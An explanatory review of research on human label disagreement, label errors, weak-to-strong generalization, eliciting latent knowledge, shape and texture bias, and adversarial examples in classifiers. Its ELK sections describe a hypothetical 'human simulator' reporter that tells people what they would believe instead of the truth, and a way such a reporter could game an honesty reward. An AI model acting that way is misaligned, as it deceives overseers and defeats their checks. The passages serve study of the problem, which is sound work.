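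One could instead score a classifier against the answer of one randomly chosen person. The classifier that gives "cat" 70% would then be right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. But calibration is still an average over many inputs. If people divide 90 to 10 on half the photographs and 50 to 50 on the other half, a classifier that gives 70% to all of them is calibrated even though it doesn't match the human proportions on any photograph. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities with the human proportions input by input, which requires several human answers for each.

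A classifier's confidence can predict its own mistakes well but people's mistakes poorly. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers in thirteen ways on CIFAR-10 images with labels from individual online workers, mistakes included. As the classifiers' confidence rose, their accuracy rose with a slope of 1.00, but the human labellers' accuracy on the same images rose with a slope of only 0.11. Most of the thirteen methods are designed to limit the effect of label errors, which would tend to remove the disagreement between people from what the classifiers learn. The classifiers did make more mistakes on images that people disagreed about, so they shared some of the human difficulties, but their confidence did not clearly reflect this.

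### Whether current language models predict disagreement

A language model can act as a classifier without training on the task if the prompt lists the categories and asks for one. Its training text includes a great deal of argument, which might help it predict where people differ. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can do this to some extent, but usually less well than a much smaller model trained on many people's answers.

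In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label 2,000 Reddit comments using 28 categories of emotion. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the proportion in each category with the proportion among human annotators. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average gap was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the language models and 0.30 for a small RoBERTa model trained on the same collection. The language models' uncertainty also correlated less with human disagreement (0.20 to 0.24) than RoBERTa's did (0.47). The comparison may favor RoBERTa, which could have trained on some of the test comments. Each comment also had only three to five annotators, so even a perfect forecast would have differed somewhat from the recorded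 proportions.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 combinations of model size, prompt and style of reasoning on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Asking a model what share of annotators would say yes captured disagreement much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Small models trained on thousands of items with repeated human labels still beat the best language models in most of the tests.

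Ni and colleagues also tested the models on items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. A model that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on any of these items. The language models' average error was larger in every setting, at 19 to 29 points, so they often failed to detect that people were divided. Developers had trained some of the models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. On these items, those models beat ordinary chat models built on the same base in only 18% of matched comparisons.

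Ni and colleagues found that ordinary chat models improved when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven reasoning models' probabilities before and after reasoning on Nie and colleagues' items. Reasoning brought nearly all of the models a little closer to the human proportions. They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched people's answers. The choice of model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in that match. Reasoning seems to determine the top answer but to have much less influence on how a model divides the remaining probability.

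Making models larger does not reliably help either. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, 2026) tested two families of multimodal models on social media posts. The largest models tended to do best where annotators agreed but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that accept images, and all matched the human answers less well when given a photograph than when given its caption. Each item had only five annotators, so the human proportions were rough, but accuracy also fell, from 83% to 55% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

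Combining many models does not help much, because they tend to make the same errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models each label Nie and colleagues' items once and treated the labels as votes. The votes estimated the proportion of people choosing each label about as accurately as asking 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people per item, depending on the collection. Li and colleagues calculate that adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most 4.0 people. Asking each model for the proportions, as Ni and colleagues did, might produce more accurate estimates from the same models.

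## When the labellers are wrong

When people split 70 to 30 over which animal is in a blurry photograph, they may all be answering sensibly, but there is still a fact about which animal it was. Labellers are usually trying to report such a fact. A model trained on their labels could learn to predict either the fact or the labeller's answer. Only examples with wrong labels can show which it has learned, because the fact and the answer are the same whenever the label is correct.

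### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 fox photographs in a collection are labelled "cat". The workers may have clicked the wrong button now and then, in which case the 200 are a random selection. Or the workers may all mistake grey foxes for cats, and the 200 are the grey foxes. The labels are 80% accurate in both cases.

If the errors are random, each photograph of a fox had an 80% chance of being labelled "fox". The best prediction under cross-entropy is then 80% "fox" for each of these photographs, so the classifier's top answer is always right, and it is more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

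If the workers always label grey foxes "cat", a classifier can reach zero loss by predicting 100% "fox" for the red foxes and 100% "cat" for the grey ones, even though it is then wrong about a fifth of the foxes. A classifier that gave "fox" 80% every time would have an average loss of 0.50. So the objective rewards the classifier for learning to recognise grey foxes and labelling them "cat". More photographs labelled by the same people would not correct this, and the classifier would get a perfect score on a test set they had labelled.

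The classifier can copy this mistake only if it can tell grey foxes from red ones. If the photographs were too small and dark for that, the classifier couldn't distinguish the wrong labels from random errors, and its best prediction would again be 80% "fox" for all of them. So whether a model repeats its labellers' systematic errors depends on what it can detect as well as on the labels.

### How much random error a network can tolerate

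Networks can learn from labels that are almost entirely random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures for each one. With 100 added, about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10 by pure chance. A convolutional network trained on this data recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. With 10 random labels for each correct one, another network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 5 on ImageNet, the right category was among a network's top five answers 70% of the time.

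The networks still learned when the wrong labels were unevenly spread. With 20 unreliable labels for each correct one, the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. However, the networks needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grew. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

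In all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the individual picture, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to have a wrong label than a neat one. Human labellers usually make mistakes on particular kinds of picture, such as the pet ferrets labelled as a wild species in ImageNet, so we can't conclude much about the grey foxes from these results.

### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

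*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied labels with more realistic errors. The OpenAI team wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Such systems did not exist, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task.
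2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. This score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

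It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if the student does as well as the model trained on correct labels.

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which matched 56.6% of ImageNet's labels. The student was a simple classifier built on DINO, a network that had learned from images without any labels. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's answers and 74.9% when trained on ImageNet's own labels, which count as correct here despite their errors. Training on AlexNet's answers therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and the student's higher score, or 41.5%. A student can recover a larger share of its gap and still be a worse classifier. One built on a smaller version of DINO recovered 57.8% but scored only 60.7%, because its score with ImageNet's labels was also lower.

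The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, science, ethics and other topics | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student) |
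| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size | training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which of a chatbot's replies people prefer | about 10%, rarely over 20% | training the student on the text of the replies first, without the preferences (about 10 to 20 points) |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues argue that this happens because a large model has already learned much of what it needs from its general training, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should do. They left open why the results for chatbot replies were so much worse. The "correct" labels for that task were human judgements, so a perfect score would have meant matching people's preferences.

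### Which mistakes the student copies

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

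Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but this may only be because a large language model is bad at predicting the mistakes of a small one. To test this, Burns and colleagues kept the number of errors the same and changed how easy they were to predict. When they set up the student so that it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, it improved on them very little. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

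They then made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the reward for confidence.

Using a small model's errors in place of people's is a serious problem for applying the results to human labellers. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes, so they are probably much better at predicting people's errors than a small model's. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main reasons their results may be too optimistic. Another is that the students' general training text already contained human answers to many similar questions. The DINO experiment avoids the second problem, since that network had never seen a category label, but it still used a model's errors.

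Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that the kind of error matters more than the number. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed mathematically that, for a simple class of models, a student inherits the parts of its supervisors' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

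Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share. In the case of the grey foxes, every worker would vote "cat", and the dataset's designers could easily take the unanimous vote as a sign of reliable labels. They would need some correct labels from another source to discover the mistake.

The supervisor may also have learned a shortcut. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of photographs that usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A supervisor trained on them may partly go by the background. The paper proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that the student still beats its supervisor if it has enough examples and if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If they are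 not, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited examples. Experiments on image collections agreed with the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped consistently across ten pairs of models.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the student's limits mainly to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, in its framework, a model trained on biased labels would not reach the truth however much data it had. Both studies are theoretical and analyse much simpler learners than GPT-4, and their supervisors are not people. But the results fit the experiments, and together they make it unsafe to assume that a capable model will overcome its labellers' shared mistakes.

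### Reporting the truth or predicting what a person would believe

A model could also learn to predict people's mistakes even if its training data contained none. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen, using the example of an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor has to use information about the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, even though the picture will look normal. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer.

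The training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator would convert what the predictor represents into terms people understand. A human simulator would predict what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people can see what is going on, so they have the same loss on the training data. But if the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

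With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Any human mistake in the labels gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues call simulating the human "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a human did produce them. The classifier that labelled grey foxes "cat" learned that error from its training data. A human simulator would also make errors that were not in any label, wherever a person would be fooled.

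The human simulator is hard to rule out by changing the training objective. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator could earn this reward by listing the situations a person would think possible after watching the video, using the internal state to pick one at random, and answering as if it were true. Its answers would change with the internal state but would be no more honest.

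The researchers use these arguments only to show what could go wrong. They look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and reject the method if they find one. They do not estimate how often ordinary training produces a human simulator.

An example from an online discussion is closer to image classification. Someone who knows little biology sorts objects into trees and other things, and can't tell one fake tree from a real one. The labeller is trying to say whether the object is a tree, but actually applies some procedure to its appearance and so labels the fake a tree. A model that has to predict the label needs to learn this procedure, because a prediction based on the biological facts wouldn't match the label.

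An expert could correct the fox labels, just as ImageNet's relabellers found the biologist who could identify a snake. There may be no such expert for the fake tree. One could define the right answer as whatever the labeller would say after years of studying biology, but that might never settle the question, and their later answer would be of little use for predicting the label now. The model might still learn to distinguish real trees from fake ones if it needed to for something else, such as predicting what will happen to the object. Reporting that difference might then be easier than simulating the labeller. This becomes less likely if more capable models organise the world in ways further from human concepts.

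### Finding the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one

A model that gives false answers may still represent the true ones internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by deliberately training models to make systematic mistakes. They trained 96 of them, from eight language models and twelve sets of questions. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and a particular kind of error when the name was "Bob".

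Bob's errors follow rules that a person might plausibly use. He judges whether a city is the capital of its region by whether it is the region's largest city. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he labels 35 + 24 = 69 true and 35 + 24 = 59 false.

The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representation as input, to predict whether the correct answer was yes or no. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. On Bob's prompts, a probe would disagree with the model's output if it had learned to detect the correct answer, and agree if it had learned to detect what the model was about to say.

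Most probes on the middle layers detected the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for Bob's false answers and Alice's true ones. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, since people can usually check only the easier answers. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random true item above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

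In later layers, some probes followed the model's false output instead. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model will say, so the training data could not determine which of the two a probe would learn. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator. The researchers could resolve it here only because they knew the right answers to Bob's questions.

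These models had also been rewarded for correct answers in half of their contexts, and a name in the prompt identified that half. A classifier trained on human labels may lack this advantage. If its labellers always mistake grey foxes for cats, it gets no examples of the correct answer and no sign that anything is wrong. Its internal representation would then have to separate grey foxes from cats for some other reason, although having to recognise both animals might well be enough.

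Later studies have recovered other kinds of hidden information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could find the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal representations. *MechELK* (2026) reports that its method identified the relevant knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. In this kind of test, researchers can check the recovered answer against one they already have, which nobody could do for the fake tree.

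### Labels that come from a measurement

Another way to avoid copying the labellers' mistakes is to use a label that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the input. Instead of asking people whether the object in a photograph is a tree, one could record whether it grows new leaves in the spring, since a fake that convinces the labellers still wouldn't grow any.

Researchers did something similar with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists usually grade its severity from 0 to 4, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. A network trained only on these grades would learn to predict them, and would miss anything the scale leads radiologists to overlook. The researchers instead made the patient's own pain score for each knee the main target, with the grades and radiologists'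 other findings as secondary targets. They trained and developed the network on 25,049 X-ray observations and tested it on 11,320 from other patients.

The network's prediction accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The grade added no clear information about pain beyond the network's prediction. The grade and the other features radiologists commonly record accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network was probably using something in the X-rays that radiologists do not record.

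The network's predictions made the most difference for patients whose pain the grades explained badly. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than other patients. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, while differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the pain that the grades leave unexplained therefore seems to correspond to something visible in the knee, rather than only to causes outside it, such as stress. When the researchers left all Black patients out of the training data, the network explained much less of the gap, although still more than the grades did.

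A pain score is still a human report, with its own errors. Stress or a bad night's sleep can change it, but if these leave no trace in the X-ray, they only add noise that the network cannot predict. The network could learn a systematic error if the X-ray showed signs of a patient's race or income, because it could then predict pain from those signs. The researchers checked for this and found that the network still predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, income group or level of education. They could not determine which features of the knee it was using.

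## Which features classifiers use to reach the human answer

To find out which features a classifier uses, such as those the pain-predicting network found in the knee X-rays, experimenters have to change the features and see whether the answer changes. This is difficult with ordinary photographs, because an animal with a cat's outline nearly always has a cat's fur too.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

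Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and divided nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

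The team had also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, where they did much worse than people. But these networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because such images were unfamiliar, not because they lacked texture. The mixed pictures look more like photographs, and each contains evidence for two answers.

There were 1,280 of these pictures, covering 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues made them only from images that all four of the networks in the test classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The result is a measure called shape bias:

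shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

Shape bias is the share of answers that match a picture's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. Many answers matched neither, because some of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

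The training images strongly affected whether the network relied on shape or texture. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images.

Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make a network learn whole shapes. A version of ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide had the right category among its top five answers for 70% of these photographs, compared with 93% for the full network. On the repainted photographs, the restricted version scored 10% and the full network scored 79%.

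The test shows whether a network relies on shape or texture when the two conflict. They rarely conflict in the labelled data, so training did little to reward favouring one over the other. A network could need both cues to recognise an ordinary cat and still answer "elephant" when shown a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture.

### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test measures which cue a network prefers, not how much it depends on each. The paper also makes three objections to the test's design.

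- The textures contained more than texture. They carried over colours and pieces of outline, and Geirhos and colleagues had made some of them from many copies of an object, such as bottles. A network that answered "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. A network that adds up local evidence from across the image would therefore get more evidence for the texture.
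- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

The icons seem unlikely to explain a figure as high as 95.9%, but the other two objections could greatly affect the networks' scores.

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs and suppressed one feature at a time. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. This time people chose from written category names in alphabetical order or answered "not clear". Nobody saw more than one version of the same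 photograph.

The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
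| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned photographs | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were shuffled in 36 small tiles, even though shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact. A model that relied mainly on texture should have done well on these images. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape. This change was also the hardest for people, though they lost much less accuracy.

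The comparison between 28% and 80% probably exaggerates the difference between shape and texture. By the team's measures, shuffling the tiles left about 18% of a photograph's shape information, while a nearly identical version of the filter left about 52% of its texture. A filter that removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape might have hurt the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that texture alone was not enough for this network, but weaker evidence that texture mattered little.

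Newer training raised ResNet-50's score on images with disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%, without a change of architecture. This fits earlier work, cited by Burgert and colleagues, in which changes to training, such as blurring the images, raised shape bias more than changes to architecture did. But some modern training methods blank out parts of each image, so the newer networks may have scored higher because they were trained on damaged images. EfficientNet, also trained with a modern recipe, scored only 24%. CLIP scored within 3 percentage points of people on every type of image alteration, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from captions.

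The two experiments are compatible because a network can need the outline of an ear to recognise an ordinary cat and still classify by texture when elephant skin covers the whole picture.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance by far the most. When they suppressed two features at once, the networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

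In the medical collections, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. This makes sense for stained tissue or skin, where colour helps doctors diagnose disease. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on images of the retina or skin.

The networks for satellite images relied most on texture, and also lost accuracy without colour. Fields and residential areas have repeated surface patterns but no characteristic outline. Even with the same architecture and similar training, the features a classifier uses depend on what predicts the label in its dataset. A shape bias measured on images of cats and bottles is therefore weak evidence about which features a network uses on tissue slides.

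### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

Experimenters know what they want to remove when they shuffle tiles or remove colour, but they can't target the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues reported in this way, because nobody can see them. Ilyas and colleagues isolated these patterns using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, often so slightly that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts the best-known case, in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a faint change to the pixels.

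A pattern can predict a category well and still be easy to reverse. Suppose each photograph has 2,500 pixels with values from 0 to 1. In photographs of cats, a fixed half of the pixels are on average 0.005 brighter than usual and the other half 0.005 darker, while photographs of other animals have the opposite pattern. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently by about 0.1, so nobody could see the pattern. But a network could add up the differences from usual in the first half and subtract those in the second. The total would average 12.5 for cats and −12.5 for other animals, with a random variation of about 5, so its sign would give the right answer more than 99% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 against the pattern would change the average total for cats from 12.5 to −12.5.

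Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. Here *y* is 1 for a cat and −1 for anything else, and *f*(*x*) is the feature's value for photograph *x*, scaled to average zero. The feature is also robust if this average stays above zero even after someone changes every photograph in the most damaging way that the limit on small changes allows. The total in the example is useful but not robust.

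Their main experiment tested whether real photographs contain features of this kind.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a category at random. A photograph of a dog might get "cat".
3. They altered the dog's pixels very slightly, until the network classified the photograph as a cat.
4. They gave the altered photograph the label "cat". To a person it still shows a dog, so the label looks like a mistake.
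5. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their original labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and the 10% expected from guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same procedure gave 87.9% and normal training gave 96.6%.

In the altered collection, dogs appear under every label about equally often, so a dog's visible shape doesn't help predict the label. Only the faint alterations correlate with the labels, which means the new network must have learned from them. It then recognised cats in unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain some of the same patterns.

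The alterations may have made the dog look very slightly like a cat in ways that people could also recognise. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis which found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of their experiment addresses this by giving every photograph from one category the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, become "cat". The visible shape of a dog now predicts the label "cat" perfectly, so a network that learned this rule would call ordinary dogs cats. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

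If a feature were brittle only because it mixed something familiar, such as an ear, with meaningless detail that is easy to alter, the alterations would have changed only that detail. A network that learned from them would then have failed on ordinary photographs.

These results suggest that in many adversarial examples, the network is responding to faked evidence of a kind that is usually reliable. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation does not cover every case, because another researcher has constructed adversarial examples from which a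 new network learns nothing useful.

The experiment shows that the brittle patterns are enough to classify many photographs, but not how much an ordinary network uses them when it can also use the ears. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* comes closer to measuring this. It first repeats the experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on the altered images scored 59% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%).

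The researchers then trained other networks on the original images with a penalty for changing their answers when an image was altered slightly, which discourages them from using brittle patterns. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, and on tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%. Some of the loss could come from the penalty making training harder in general, but the drop suggests that the ordinary networks gained accuracy from the brittle patterns.

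### Patterns that people miss, or artefacts

A pattern can help to predict "cat" without being a property of cats. Buckner, a philosopher, argues that the debate over adversarial examples has wrongly treated every pattern as either signal or noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, something that the method of observation introduces. For example, lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where a bright lamp is, even though the flare is produced in the camera lens and isn't part of the scene.

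However, a pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, and plumage that looks drab to people can look vivid to them. These colours are a real feature of the plumage. The brittle patterns could be artefacts, like the flare, or real features, like the plumage colours, and we cannot determine which from the accuracy of a classifier that uses them.

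Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a pattern is an artefact. One is to trace how the pattern arises. Engineers did this with checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which came from one step in the network and largely disappeared when they changed it. Another is to study the same data with very different methods, since a pattern that only one method picks up is more likely to be an artefact. The third is to see whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a disturbance of vision, when cycling through a German forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. During his time in Germany, the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

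In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) focuses more on what follows if some of the patterns are real. He argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", parts that function like a concept in some tasks but fail in others where a real concept would succeed. For example, one network that generated pictures of bedrooms had parts that produced beds and others that added greyish-violet smudges. Boge takes this to suggest that the network had learned correlations between pixels and had no concept of a bed.

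Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. Boge worries about the reverse case, in which a network succeeds because it has found something real for which people have no concept. Freiesleben notes that Boge draws on Ilyas and colleagues for the idea that networks could develop proxies for scientific concepts that people have never learned. Scientists would then have accurate predictions that they couldn't understand. But this problem arises only if the patterns that networks find reflect something in the world, which Buckner regards as an open question.

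Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect tried Buckner's second test. They made one set of images that contained only robust features and another that contained only brittle ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise from an image. They then trained a probe on each network's internal representations and compared its accuracy with that of a probe built from normal images.

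On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks trained on the brittle features alone reached 65% of normal accuracy when trained with labels, but only 14% when trained to remove noise. Networks trained on the robust features reached 88% with labels and 86% with noise removal. Adversarial examples made for a network trained in one way rarely fooled networks trained in another. Li and colleagues conclude that the brittle features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training than real features.

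This supports the artefact explanation, but not decisively. The team extracted the brittle features from a network trained with labels, so training with labels would be expected to recover them best. A faint pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs may also do little to help a network remove noise.

The medical results are similarly ambiguous. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the networks trained only on brittle patterns did little better than guessing in four of the five collections. The networks trained with the penalty did better than ordinary ones in four of the five, with 61% against 28% on retinal scans. The brittle patterns therefore behave like shortcuts when image quality changes, but blur would also hide a real pattern if it was fine enough.

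*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a network could be using the whiskers, but in a way that a tiny change can disrupt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes this vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

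People can partly see what the networks respond to. Buckner describes a study in which people looked at images that seemed like nonsense and guessed which labels a computer had given them. They did much better than chance on most of the images. A brittle feature can therefore still be visible to people, and the patterns the networks respond to are probably a mixture of real features and artefacts.

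### Training networks to look where people look

Researchers can also try to make a network use the same features people do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) first measured how much the features used by networks and people differed. It used data from ClickMe, an online game in which players selected the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognising the object. The game had produced importance maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs. People mostly chose the faces of animals and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel.

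For each of 84 networks, the team made a comparable map showing how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. They calculated the correlation between the human and network maps, scaled so that 100% is the level of agreement between two groups of people. DenseNet121 matched the human maps best, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match tended to get worse as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet correctly, reached 22%. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than a single average map did, and that map mainly marked the centre of the picture.

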